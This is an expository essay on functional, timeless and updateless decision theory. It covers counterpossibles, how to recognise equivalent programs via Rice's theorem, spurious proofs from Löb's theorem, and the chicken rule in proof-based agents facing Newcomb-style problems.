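- The do operator, which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation, sets one variable to a chosen value, recalculates everything that depends on it, and leaves the rest alone.

CDT's formula is almost the same, except that the do operator sets the agent's physical action instead of the output of her decision function, as in FDT. With the 99% accurate predictor, setting the output to "one box" makes box B 99% likely to be full, and setting it to "two boxes" makes it 1% likely, so FDT's formula picks "one box".

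The function appears inside its own definition, but this self-reference is harmless. The quotation marks (underlining in the original) indicate the name of a variable in the agent's model. She can have a variable with that name without knowing its value, just as she can write down "678 × 987" before multiplying. The model can refer to itself using the same trick that lets a contrarian agent write out her own code.

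The calculation may never finish. FDT is supposed to return an action for every input, and with a finite set of actions the agent has only finitely many averages to compare. But Yudkowsky and Soares allow infinitely many possible outcomes, so a program may only be able to approximate each average more and more closely. If two actions are exactly equal in value, the program may keep improving its estimates forever without establishing that they are equal. A rule for breaking ties doesn't help if the program can't detect the tie. The program could stop once the estimates were within a cent of each other, but it would then be following an approximation to FDT.

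Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the formula is "intractable" for any realistic model of the world. They study the ideal case because they expect bounded versions of CDT, EDT and FDT to have similar strengths and weaknesses to the originals. They argue briefly for this by saying that an agent who approximates EDT will behave differently from one who approximates CDT. That is surely true, but it doesn't show that an agent who approximates FDT keeps FDT's advantages. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) defend the use of ideals more generally in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. They say that a procedure for identifying the best decision "could not be *run*, of course", but that someone who can't define the best decision in theory probably isn't ready to look for approximations to it.

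### Outputs the function does not have

Suppose an agent named Fiona follows the formula, and it returns "one box". To reach this answer, she had to consider what would happen if the formula returned "two boxes", which is as impossible as 6288 + 1048 equaling 3159. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" clause a counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares say FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is that there is no satisfactory account of counterpossibles.

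To get around this, they consider having Fiona ask what would happen if she used a different decision function, which at least sounds possible. But the predictor modelled the function she actually uses. To keep the forecast in line with her choice, she would have to imagine the predictor behaving as if her actual function had given a different answer, which is the same counterpossible.

FDT handles this differently from TDT as Yudkowsky first described it, and the difference matters for computing power. Fiona can follow the reasoning that leads to one-boxing, so she is almost certain that her function returns "one box". A follower of EDT in this position gets into trouble as her certainty becomes complete, because she can't calculate probabilities given an event that has probability zero. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a sufficiently accurate description of a deterministic agent gives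 probability zero to every action she won't take. Making her uncertain about herself would partly fix this, but they find that unsatisfactory. The do operator needs no such uncertainty, since it simply overwrites the variable. FDT's formula would therefore work even for an agent who knew her own output, as long as someone had already given her the graph. (A variant that Yudkowsky and Soares mention, which uses conditional probabilities in place of the do operator, would need probabilities for false statements of logic, and they know of no formal definition of these.)

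The graph now has to contain the answer to every counterpossible question Fiona will ask. Yudkowsky and Soares give three reasons for calling this difficulty "technical rather than philosophical".

The first is that mathematicians reason comfortably about claims such as "the twin prime conjecture is false". When Yudkowsky and Soares wrote, nobody had proved or refuted the conjecture, so the mathematicians may have been reasoning about an impossibility without knowing it, whereas Fiona is nearly sure that she is. A better comparison would be Fermat's Last Theorem, which has been proved. Yudkowsky and Soares do use it elsewhere, remarking that elliptic curves would have different properties if the theorem were false. In the earlier paper, though, Yudkowsky had used the theorem to make nearly the opposite point, that now it has been proved, supposing it false makes it possible to prove anything.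 The later remark leaves open which properties of elliptic curves should change.

The second reason is more convincing. Fiona only needs to know how a particular predictor's forecast would differ if her function had a different output, which doesn't require a theory of all counterpossibles. This is easy to determine if the predictor runs an exact copy of her, but if it uses shortcuts, somebody has to work out which parts of its reasoning depend on her function. There is no general method for deciding when two systems compute the same thing.

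The third reason is that people already do this fairly well. They notice when others are predicting them and take it into account, which shows that useful rules of thumb exist. But people have disagreed about Newcomb's problem for more than half a century, so these rules don't settle which graph is correct.

An experimenter can often work out a causal graph by changing one thing and watching what else changes, but nobody can make a fixed function return a different output. Yudkowsky argues that TDT's predictions are still testable, since an agent can take both boxes once out of curiosity and find box B empty, as predicted. However, that agent's procedure returns "both boxes" on that occasion, so she learns what happens to curious agents without observing what would have happened if a one-boxing procedure had returned a different answer.

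The difficulty seems technical where everyone agrees on the graph, as with exact copies. In other cases, nobody has said what would make one graph right and another wrong, and that is a philosophical question. Yudkowsky and Soares come close to conceding this when they call discovering the graph's dependencies perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. They are also unsure whether Pearl's framework can handle it. More computing power wouldn't solve the problem, because nobody has yet defined what the computer should compute.

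### Dai's mathematical intuition

In UDT, the world is a program that calls the agent's program S. S can't choose by running the world program to see what happens, because the world program would call S, which would run the world program again, and so on forever.

*Towards a New Decision Theory* rules this method out in passing. Discussing how S should choose its output, Dai remarks that the answer isn't "Run S", because a designer who is still deciding what S should be can't settle the matter by running it. That reason has nothing to do with endless loops, but the design he goes on to describe avoids the loop as well.

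S contains a list of the world programs it cares about, P1, P2 and so on. It looks inside them and consults what Dai calls a "mathematical intuition subroutine". For each output Y that S might return, the subroutine gives a probability to every combination of execution histories E1, E2 and so on. An execution history is a full record of what a program does. S returns the Y with the highest value of

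Σ P_Y(E1, E2, …) × U(E1, E2, …),

where P_Y is the probability given output Y, and U is how much S values those histories. A world program may run forever, since S only has to judge its history. S itself has to stop.

In the counterfactual mugging, for example, S has to estimate the output of a subroutine that predicts S. Suppose S's intuition gives probability q that the predictor forecasts payment if S pays, and probability r that it forecasts payment if S refuses. Paying is worth 50 + 5,000q dollars on average, and refusing is worth 100 + 5,000r. S should pay whenever q is more than one percentage point higher than r. S can decide this with only a rough idea of how the prediction depends on its choice, without running the predictor to the end.

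The remaining difficulty is all in the intuition subroutine, which Dai says he is assuming exists, since logical uncertainty is an open problem. To be useful, the subroutine must always answer in finite time. It can't run the world program to completion, because that would run S, and S would call the subroutine again. It has to estimate, or prove things about the programs without running them.

Dai describes one case where S can do without such insight. S must predict the colour of each ball that someone draws from an urn with five red and five white balls. It can generate many prediction rules at random, calculate the average score each would get, and choose a good one. This creates no loop, because each trial uses the rule in place of S. The method works because the score depends only on the predictions. It wouldn't work for the mugging, where the predictor examines S's code rather than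 the rule S is trying out. Fiona had the same problem when she tried to imagine using a different decision function.

In the comments, Dai suggests picturing the ideal version of a closely related design as a giant lookup table, which the agent's creator fills in beforehand using "infinite time and computing power". The agent only looks up its answers, so it always halts and never has to think about itself. The creator does all the unlimited computing, including working out how predictors would respond to each possible table. A real agent would approximate the table.

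### Which limits the theories need

None of the three theories requires the agent to be weaker than the predictor. Yudkowsky's predictor has enough power to run Andy in full, but a predictor that used a reliable shortcut would work equally well, because its forecast would still depend on the output of Andy's procedure.

The theories also don't give the agent a deadline or penalize her for thinking longer. Soares and Fallenstein doubt that a CDT diagram with a single node for the action can easily represent an agent that might overheat and whose actions take different amounts of computation. The same doubt applies to TDT and FDT, whose diagrams also have a single node for the procedure's output. Fast and slow one-boxers therefore look the same in the diagram, even though a predictor with a step limit may pay only the fast ones.

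In the table, "no" means that the assumption doesn't require that particular limit.

| Assumption | (a) Always halts | (b) Fixed budget of steps | (c) Does not know every logical consequence | (d) Weaker than the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDT: the agent's computation has a single fixed output | Yes, on the problem she faces | No | No | No |
| TDT: she doesn't yet know that output | No | No | Yes, about her own choice | No |
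| FDT: the function returns an action for every input | Yes | No | No | No |
| FDT: she compares the exact average value of every action | Yes, each comparison must finish | No, and a budget could prevent it | No | No |
| FDT: a graph shows what would change if her output were different | No | No | No, if someone supplies the graph | No |
| UDT: a subroutine gives probabilities for each possible output | Yes, including the subroutine | No | Yes | No |

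## How can an agent tell which other programs compute the same function?

FDT's graph has to include everything that depends on the output of the agent's decision function. Exact copies of the agent are easy to spot, but a predictor may reach her answers with a very different program. In Newcomb's problem, if she doesn't see the connection, she will treat the contents of box B as already settled, take both boxes and find B empty.

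### Rice's theorem

Two programs are equivalent if they halt on the same inputs and return the same outputs whenever they halt. Their code can look completely different. Equivalent programs always share certain properties, such as "returns the square of its input". Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property. The theorem doesn't cover "is under a hundred lines long", because equivalent programs can differ in length.

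It does cover "computes the same function as Fiona", the FDT agent from the previous section. Suppose a checker could always recognise this property. Anyone could then use it to solve the halting problem:

1. Take any program R.
2. Write a program T that runs R, throws away the result, then runs Fiona's procedure on T's input and returns her answer.
3. If R halts, T always gives Fiona's answer, so T computes her function. If R runs forever, T never answers anything, so it doesn't.
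4. The checker's verdict on T therefore reveals whether R halts. No program can do this for every R, so the checker can't exist.

We only need to write T down and give it to the checker, without ever running it. *Rice's theorem*, a course page at Sofia University, gives the same construction with a program that squares numbers in place of Fiona.

A predictor can avoid the diagonal argument because it only has to predict one agent. Fixing the agent doesn't help the checker, which still has to handle every program the agent might meet. Asking only about Newcomb's problem doesn't help either, because T gives Fiona's answer to that problem only if R halts.

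A defender of FDT can reply that Fiona only needs to recognise the programs that fill her boxes, and Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a proof that a particular predictor computes her function. FDT would then use only the dependencies she can find, and she would sometimes miss one.

### Checking a finite table

A program can check whether two others compute the same function if both are sure to halt and only finitely many inputs matter. It runs both on each of those inputs and compares the answers.

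For example, suppose two programs play Newcomb's problem. Each receives the predictor's accuracy as a whole number of percent, p, from 0 to 100.

- Program 1 works out that taking only box B is worth $10,000p on average and that taking both is worth $1,001,000 − $10,000p. It returns whichever choice is worth more.
- Program 2 returns "one box" if p is at least 51, and "both boxes" otherwise.

| Accuracy p | Only B is worth | Both are worth | Program 1 | Program 2 |
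|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $500,000 | $501,000 | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| 50.1 | $501,000 | $500,000 | One box | Both boxes |
| 50.9 | $509,000 | $492,000 | One box | Both boxes |
| 51 | $510,000 | $491,000 | One box | One box |

Whether the programs compute the same function depends on which inputs are allowed. If p must be a whole number, they do. Checking all 101 inputs would confirm this, but a little algebra is quicker, since Program 1 returns "one box" whenever p is above 50.05, and the first whole number above that is 51. If p may have one decimal place, there are 1,001 inputs, and the programs disagree on nine of them.

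Checking every input quickly becomes impractical as inputs get longer. If the input is a description 100 bits long, there are about 10^30 possible inputs, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years. A proof can be much shorter than checking every input, as the algebra was, but a short proof may not exist.

No general method can tell whether two programs compute the same function over infinitely many inputs, even if both are guaranteed to halt. For any program R, we can write a program that takes a number n and returns 1 if R halts within n steps and 0 otherwise. This program always halts. If R never halts, it computes the same function as a program that always returns 0, and if R does halt, it doesn't. A method for comparing always-halting programs would therefore solve the halting problem.

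### Agreement and similarity

Even a complete table doesn't show what depends on what. Fiona takes one box in Newcomb's problem. A painted sign that reads "one box" gives the same answer, but a predictor that consulted the sign would fill her box whatever her function returned. Agreement on the problem she faces is therefore too weak a test. (She also can't fill in that row of the table until she has decided.)

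Requiring two programs to agree on every input is too strict. In Soares and Levinstein's twin prisoner's dilemma, the other agent runs only "a close approximation" of the first agent's algorithm, so the two will presumably disagree on some inputs. They accept that a full version of FDT needs a notion of similarity between algorithms and an account of counterpossibles. They leave both to future work because they think FDT's verdicts are clear in the cases they discuss.

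The relevant similarity between two programs is whether they would change their answers together on the problem at hand, and the percentage of matching answers doesn't measure this. Programs 1 and 2 agree on more than 99% of the inputs with one decimal place, but at 50.5% accuracy the answer of one doesn't predict the answer of the other.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, asks in his critique *On Functional Decision Theory* what stays fixed when an agent supposes that her function returned a different output. Suppose FDT recommends one act in problem P and another in problem P′. If she imagines a different recommendation in P, does the recommendation in P′ stay the same? If it may change too, FDT could recommend an act in P because of the benefits of a different act in P′.

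Schwarz also doubts that the numbers in FDT's formula are still probabilities. When Fiona supposes that her function returned "both boxes", she presumably stays certain of basic arithmetic. But arithmetic implies that it returned "one box", and in standard probability theory anything that follows from a certainty is also certain.

Schwarz's most vivid case is about a man deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make him miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father followed FDT and faced exactly the same choice. If FDT recommended against children, he might never have existed, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So FDT tells him to have children, although nothing he does now can affect whether he was born. A defender could answer that a policy which makes one's own existence likelier is worth some misery. Schwarz would reply that the man already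 exists, and that how he came to exist is irrelevant to his choice. Getting better at recognising equivalent programs wouldn't settle this disagreement, and the man might then have to consider more ancestors who followed the same decision procedure.

### What does a physical system compute?

Rice's theorem is about programs in a language that fixes the meaning of each symbol, but brains and calculators don't come with such a language. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that there is no objective fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm.

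He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the sign marks negative numbers in the foreign country too, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then returns its negative, so the two calculators run different algorithms. If the sign marks positive numbers there, they run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. The physical facts are the same under both interpretations.

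The same is true of a predictor that simulates the agent. According to MacAskill, she should take one box on one reading of the predictor's symbols and two on another, and nothing makes either reading correct. He adds that, on most accounts of physical computation, a single process can run many algorithms at once. Part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's algorithm under some reading, and she would then have to imagine the economy changing along with her choice of boxes.

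The foreign calculator is the easier half of this objection to answer. A commenter on MacAskill's essay points out that the two calculators are isomorphic, meaning that a fixed relabelling turns each one's answers into the other's. If a simulation of the agent prints "une boîte" instead of "one box", she can ignore the difference, because she cares whether the predictor then puts the million in the box, and how anyone interprets the symbols doesn't change where the money is.

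The economy is a harder case because someone with a complete record of what it did could always pair its states with the agent's outputs after the fact. Abram Demski, who works on theories of this kind, agrees in his comments on the essay that a satisfactory account of computation shouldn't allow this, and that nobody has one yet. He thinks other theories need such an account too. For example, anyone who believes that suffering depends on which computations a brain carries out has to say when a physical system carries out a given computation.

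### Pragmatic FDT

A proposal from 2026, called pragmatic FDT or p-FDT, tries to do without a general definition of "the same algorithm". It counts two algorithms as equivalent only if someone can construct the equivalence. In symbols, an agent's procedure f matches a process g if there is a reversible relabelling φ of inputs and outputs such that

g = φ ∘ f ∘ φ⁻¹.

The agent's function f and another program's function g are the same up to relabelling if translating g's input into the agent's terms, applying f and translating the answer back gives what g would have returned. The relabelling needn't cover everything the two systems do. For example, thermostats from rival companies may share no circuitry and still switch the heating on under the same conditions.

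A p-FDT agent works out what CDT recommends and keeps it as a default. She then looks for relabellings that are probably correct and calculates the best policy for each, assuming the matching process will follow whatever policy she adopts. She weights the result by the probability that the match is real. If the best of these policies beats the default, she adopts it.

An agent can look for programs that compute the same function as hers by using ordinary engineering methods, such as comparing source code or running both programs on many inputs to see whether their outputs ever differ. If a predictor is said to be accurate, she can run randomised trials to test whether it tracks people's decisions or only something correlated with them. If someone made up a mapping between her brain and the economy after seeing how both behaved, it would fail on the first new input.

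Suppose an agent facing Newcomb's problem gives probability q to the claim that the forecast follows her choice, and otherwise regards the contents of box B as settled. Taking only box B then gains her $1,000,000q on average and costs her $1,000, so she should do it if q is above 0.1%. She doesn't need to be certain that the forecast follows her choice, which makes Rice's theorem much less of a problem. In many cases she will find no match and follow causal decision theory. She can't assume that she would have found any match that existed, because someone could set up a process that matches hers if and only if she fails to discover it.

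This is a workable way to decide which programs to count, but it gives up some of FDT's ambition. Agents who are better at finding matches will make different choices from agents who are worse at it, and both will have followed the theory correctly. Testing also can't establish why two systems agree, which the theory relies on. They may agree on every test because one depends on the other's function, or because someone built both to print "one box".

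### Predictors that sort people into groups

MacAskill describes a predictor much like the one that uses brown shoes, except that it uses nationality, because Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. He argues that FDT would recommend taking both boxes. Since most ways of predicting people don't involve running their algorithms, FDT would then recommend taking both boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem, which was supposed to motivate the theory.

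Neal's August 2026 analysis shows with an example how such a predictor could work. Suppose 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. A predictor that forecasts each group's majority choice is correct for 73% of the people who take one box and 89% of those who take both. It can make these figures equal by forecasting "one box" for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 13.9% of the larger one. It is then correct for 77% of each kind of person. Under EDT, taking only box B is worth $770,000 and taking both is worth $231,000.

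Neal, who favours CDT, thinks FDT may recommend taking both boxes here. If so, its defenders would lose a favourite argument, that people who take one box end up richer, because it would count against FDT as well. He also considers a way for FDT to recommend one box. The predictor's statistics come from earlier participants with their own decision functions, and the agent might imagine their choices changing along with hers. Neal calls this "a rather extravagant hypothetical".

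Demski takes the idea more seriously. Perhaps 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and it explains why they and the agent choose as they do. If she imagines choosing differently, she should imagine that they do too, though this may not be enough to change the forecast. In Neal's example, FDT's recommendation depends on how many one-boxers share the agent's function. Suppose she belongs to the smaller group, 55% of whom take one box, and the predictor expects each member to choose as the majority does. Suppose also that one-boxers who share her function make up 10% of the group. If her function returned "both boxes", the share taking one box would fall to 45% and the predictor would leave her box empty, so FDT recommends one box. If those who share her function made up only 4% of the group, the share would fall to 51%, the box would stay full, and FDT would recommend taking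 both.

MacAskill objects to sudden switches like this. He imagines a long series of cases in which a simple physical cause gradually becomes more like a predictor, and finds it implausible that one tiny change should reverse what the agent ought to do. A commenter replies that all theories have thresholds, since a slight rise in one hotel's price can send a traveller to another. But the traveller switches when the hotels are almost equally good, whereas an all-or-nothing test for "same algorithm" could suddenly change the relative value of the two choices by a million dollars. Using the probability q helps, because the two choices are worth the same at the 0.1% threshold. It doesn't fully answer MacAskill, though, because q assumes there is a fact about whether the algorithms are the same, and he denies that.

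The nationality case seems less damaging than he suggests, because Yudkowsky and Soares argue for taking one box only when the predictor models the agent. But then they can't also argue for FDT by saying that its followers get rich whenever someone predicts them well.

### What more computing power would settle

With more time, Fiona could check larger tables and search for longer proofs. With a halting oracle, she could learn whether two programs that always halt agree on infinitely many inputs by asking once whether a search for a disagreement would ever halt. Programs that may run forever are harder to compare, but the stronger oracle that Turing described in 1938 would be enough to compare them. As with halting, neither oracle gives a general method for comparing programs that can consult that same oracle.

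Even an oracle couldn't settle what MacAskill's calculators compute, because two people who knew everything about the machines could still read the minus sign differently. Schwarz's question about what to hold fixed also needs a rule before any calculation can begin. When predictors use categories, more computing power would solve only part of the problem. A fast enough computer could simulate everyone in Neal's smaller group and count how many of them reason as Fiona does, but she still wouldn't know whether to imagine them all choosing differently when she does.

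## What happens when an agent can prove what it will do?

Fiona needs a graph of everything that depends on her decision function, and there is no general method for drawing it. A program that proves theorems about other programs doesn't need this graph. If it can prove "if I take one box, I get $1,000,000", the proof already accounts for the predictor, however strange the predictor's code is. But such a program can also prove theorems about itself, perhaps including what it will choose.

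### Choosing by proof

In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein try both approaches. They begin with a graph like FDT's and consider a prisoner's dilemma in which the opponent does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. The graph should show the opponent's move depending partly on the agent's algorithm and partly on chance. A method that only detects exact copies of the agent wouldn't produce this graph. It is also unclear how changing one algorithm's node should affect other algorithms that merely correlate with it.

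Their other attempt, proof-based UDT, replaces the graph with proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. PA can describe programs because a programmer can encode any program as a number. The agent is a program A, and the world is a program U that calls A and returns a payoff. A has the source code of both, and works as follows:

1. List the possible payoffs from best to worst.
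2. For each payoff u in turn, and for each action a, check whether PA proves "A() = a → U() = u". Here A() and U() are the programs' outputs, and the arrow means "if … then".
3. Return the first action that passes the check. If none does, return a default action.

Suppose this agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an identical program. A player gets 3 for exploiting the other, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, and 0 for being exploited. The agent first looks for a way to get 3. It finds no proof that cooperating yields 3, and none that defecting does, because the other program would defect too. It then finds a proof that cooperating yields 2, without needing to be told that the programs are identical, and so it cooperates.

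The arrow in "A() = a → U() = u" is weaker than an ordinary "if". The statement is true whenever U returns u, and also whenever A doesn't return a. So if PA proves that the agent won't take some action, it also proves, in this weaker sense, both that taking the action pays nothing and that taking it pays a million dollars.

### How a valid proof can cost the agent $5

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and only cares about money. The world program returns 5 if A returns 5, and 10 if A returns 10. The agent spends a long time looking for a proof of any statement of the form

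(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y),

where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. It takes the $5 if it finds a proof with x greater than y, and otherwise it takes the $10. There is an easy proof with x = 5 and y = 10, so the $10 looks like a safe bet. In fact, if the agent searches long enough, it takes the $5.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If PA can prove "if PA proves P, then P is true", then PA can prove P. With □P for "PA proves P", this is

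□(□P → P) → □P.

One might expect PA to accept "if PA proves P, then P" for every P, since people generally trust its proofs. By Löb's theorem, it accepts this only for statements it can prove anyway. The proof goes like this:

1. Using a self-reference trick like the contrarian agent's, write a sentence L that PA can prove equivalent to "if PA proves L, then P".
2. Suppose PA proves L. Then it proves "if PA proves L, then P". It can also verify the proof of L, so it proves "PA proves L". Together these give a proof of P.
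3. We assumed that PA proves "if PA proves P, then P". So if PA proves L, then P is true.
4. PA can carry out steps 2 and 3 itself, so it proves "if PA proves L, then P". This is equivalent to L, so PA proves L.
5. By step 2, PA proves P.

Now let P be the statement "(A() = 5 → U() = 5) and (A() = 10 → U() = 0)".

1. Suppose PA proves P.
2. Then the agent finds a proof with x greater than y, and takes the $5.
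3. The world returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent doesn't take the $10, so "A() = 10" is false, which makes the second half of P true as well.
5. So if PA proves P, then P is true. PA can prove this much by inspecting the two programs.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
7. The agent therefore takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Every step is valid and P is true, but only because the agent acts on it. The agent never takes the $10, so it never sees any evidence that would make it reconsider. (Step 2 assumes that the agent finds any proof that exists. This holds with a halting oracle, and a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length covers an agent that searches for a long but finite time.)

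Demski and Garrabrant admit to cheating slightly, because their agent treats the two bills differently. A fairer agent would look for any proof about each bill's payoff and take the bill with the higher proven payoff. Its choice then depends on which proofs it finds first. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the proofs of the bills' true payoffs are very short.

That only works while the world is simple. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), the programmer Vladimir Slepnev imagines a world program that does a long calculation before paying the $10. A spurious proof may be much shorter than a genuine one, because it can skip the calculation and only has to show that the agent never gets that far.

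Slepnev also describes an agent that obeys any valid proof about which action is best. By Löb's theorem, a malicious helper can give it a valid proof that makes it take the $5. This is a problem for Dai's UDT, which relies on a "mathematical intuition subroutine", because even a subroutine that never errs could lead the agent to choose the worse action. A commenter on Slepnev's earlier post, *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), gives an example with probabilities. Action 1 pays 1000 and action 2 pays 5, but the subroutine assigns 99% probability to action 1 paying 1 and to action 2 paying 5, so the agent takes action 2. Both of the subroutine's conditionals are then true, but the one about action 1 is true only because the agent didn't take it.

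### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov, who worked on these problems with Slepnev, suggested solving this by having the agent immediately take any action it proves it won't take. People call this "playing chicken with the universe". The agent goes against its own proofs much as the contrarian agent goes against a predictor's forecasts.

Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, builds the rule into an agent for Newcomb's problem. The world program fills the opaque box if A() = 1. It then pays out that box alone if A() = 1, and both boxes if A() = 2. The world and the agent can both call a halting oracle. The agent uses a formal system S, such as PA:

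1. For each action a, ask whether S proves "A() ≠ a". If it does, return a immediately.
2. For each action a, find a payoff u for which S proves "A() = a → U() = u". If there is none for some action, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest payoff found in step 2.

The agent only asks the halting oracle whether a search for a certain proof would ever halt. That search is an ordinary program, even when the statement to be proved is about oracle calls, so it doesn't matter that the oracle can't answer every question about programs that call it.

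Slepnev shows in two steps that the agent takes one box if S proves only truths. First, S proves "A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000" and "A() = 2 → U() = 1,000", which follow from the world's source code alone. Second, S proves no other payoffs. Suppose it proved "A() = 1 → U() = 42". The world can't return both 42 and 1,000,000, so S would also prove "A() ≠ 1". By the chicken rule, the agent would then return 1, unless it had already returned 2 because S proved "A() ≠ 2". Either way, S would have proved something false. So the chicken rule is never triggered, and the agent compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and takes one box. By the same argument, it takes the $10 bill.

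This requires S to be sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. Slepnev at first wrote that a failure would make S inconsistent, but a reader corrected him. A consistent system never proves both a statement and its negation, but it can still prove falsehoods. For example, if PA is consistent, then adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" gives a system that is consistent but unsound.

The model also gives a definition of an optimal choice. If S proves a payoff for every action, the chicken rule ensures that it proves only one for each, and the agent gets the highest of them. But the definition is relative to S. If S can't settle what some action pays, the agent gives up, and Slepnev had no good answer for prisoner's dilemmas between different programs, where this can easily happen. (Programs that cooperate by Löb's theorem handle some of these cases.)

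### What the agent still doesn't know

This world is deterministic, but S can't prove what the agent will do. If S proved "A() = 1", it would also prove "A() ≠ 2", and the chicken rule would make the agent return 2. S can't prove "A() ≠ 1" either, because the agent would then return 1, so the choice is undecidable in S. Someone using ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can prove that PA is sound, and hence that an agent using PA takes one box. The agent could use ZFC too, but then ZFC couldn't prove what the agent chooses.

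This agent is stronger than any Turing machine. It needs no deadline, and it needn't be weaker than its predictor, which in this model calls A. It can find out whether any statement follows from the axioms of S, and the axioms' consequences include the result of every ordinary computation that finishes. If its beliefs are just those axioms, it is logically omniscient and so isn't bounded in sense (c) either. It still doesn't know which action it will take, because that doesn't follow from its beliefs. S can prove that if S proves neither "A() ≠ 1" nor "A() ≠ 2", the agent takes one box, but S can't prove that this condition holds.

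A logically omniscient agent seemed unable to use TDT, because she would see that all her options but one involve a contradiction. Slepnev's agent avoids this because its choice depends on what S can prove, which S itself can't fully settle.

An ordinary program can't keep its choice unprovable in this way. If it halts, PA can prove what it returned, and that it returned nothing else, by writing out the whole run. An ordinary program that tried to apply the chicken rule with no limit on proof length would search forever for a proof that doesn't exist. It has to limit the length of the proofs it considers so that it stops before reaching any proof about its own choice.

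### Limits on length and the order of search

Slepnev's 2010 agent is an ordinary program of this sort. It collects every proof of "A() = a → U() = u" up to some maximum length, then takes the action with the highest proven payoff. It has no chicken rule, but a commenter on *What a reduction of “could” could look like* proves that it takes one box. The argument assumes that PA is sound and that the limit leaves room for the proofs involved:

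1. Call the action it takes x and the other one y. The highest payoff it proves for x is at least as high as the highest it proves for y.
2. Since it does take x, PA proves only the true payoff for x.
3. If PA proved two different payoffs for y, it would prove that the agent doesn't take y. It would then prove every payoff for y, including some higher than x's, and the agent would take y after all.
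4. So the agent finds only the honest payoff for each action, and takes the better one.

Another reader wondered why the agent couldn't use this argument to prove that it won't take both boxes, and so get into trouble. The argument relies on PA being consistent, which PA can't prove. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev criticised the length limit as a "magic constant" that nothing in the world program determines. If the limit is too low, the agent misses the genuine proofs. He thought a bigger problem was that nobody could say exactly how a "silly" conditional differs from a "serious" one.

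His agent does better than Demski and Garrabrant's because a bogus proof can make an action look too good, and the agent then exposes the error by taking it. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with known search order*, works this out for agents with a halting oracle. For each action, his agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and keeps the first one it can prove. He shows that its choice depends only on the true payoffs and on which payoff it tries first for each action. His rule gives these results for the two bills, if the agent prefers the $10 bill in a tie:

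| First payoff it tries for the $5 bill | First payoff it tries for the $10 bill | Bill it takes |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $0 | $5 |
| $10 | $0 | $5 |
| $0 | $0 | $10 |
| $10 | $10 | $10 |

When the agent tries $0 first for both bills, it makes the right choice for a bad reason. PA proves that the agent won't take the $5 bill, so the agent concludes that taking it would pay nothing.

Benson-Tilsen proves that only one strategy guarantees the best choice whatever the true payoffs are. The agent must start by assigning every action a payoff at least as high as any it could get. This works like the chicken rule, because any action the agent could prove it won't take would look unbeatable. He finds the rule unattractive because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge and might delete the rule if it could rewrite its code. The rule also doesn't carry over neatly to probabilities. If the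 agent immediately takes any action with probability zero, that may only raise the action's probability to an infinitesimal, which is smaller than every ordinary positive number.

### Payoffs that are real numbers

The oracle model has to compare payoffs in step 3, which is easy for whole numbers and fractions. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* (2012) objects that there is no general way to do this for real numbers, even with an oracle. As with ties in FDT's formula, approximating two equal numbers never establishes that they are equal. A halting oracle could compare numbers that ordinary programs can approximate, since it can determine whether a search for a difference ever ends. But the world program may use the oracle to produce its payoffs, and the same oracle can't always compare those. The description of a payoff can even refer to the agent's choice,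 as in "7 if A() = 1, and 3 otherwise".

The proposed repair is an ordinary program that needs neither an oracle nor a chicken rule. It spends t steps looking for proofs in S of "A() = a → U() ≥ u", where u is a rational number, and takes the action with the highest u. If S is sound, the bound for the action it takes must be true. Given enough time in Newcomb's problem, the program proves that taking one box pays at least $1,000,000. The action it chooses must then pay at least that much, so it takes one box.

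But the repair brings back an arbitrary limit, and time may run out before the agent can distinguish two close payoffs. A commenter suggested that the agent should keep going until it has upper and lower bounds on every action's payoff and the ranges no longer overlap. But S might quickly prove that the agent won't take one box, and then that taking one box pays exactly $0. The agent would compare this with exactly $1,000 for taking both, and take both. Adding the chicken rule prevents this.

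### Predicting the oracle agent with an ordinary program

*From halting oracles to modal logic* (2015) translates agents like these into provability logic, which adds the symbol □ to ordinary "and", "or" and "not". Suppose action 1 pays 10 and action 2 pays 5. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that it pays 10, and otherwise takes action 2. Write a for "the agent takes action 1" and u for "the world pays 10". Then PA proves

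u ↔ a, and
a ↔ □(a → u),

where ↔ means "if and only if". Replacing u with a in the second formula gives a ↔ □(a → a). Since PA proves "a → a" whatever a is, it also proves a. The agent takes action 1 and gets 10.

The world program can run the agent, so its formula can contain a directly. The agent can't run the world it is part of, so its formula contains a and u only inside a □. A theorem of provability logic guarantees an equivalent formula that doesn't refer to itself. An ordinary program can find this formula and check whether it is true, so it can work out what the agent does in any problem of this form with finitely many actions and payoffs, even though no ordinary program can replace the oracle in general.

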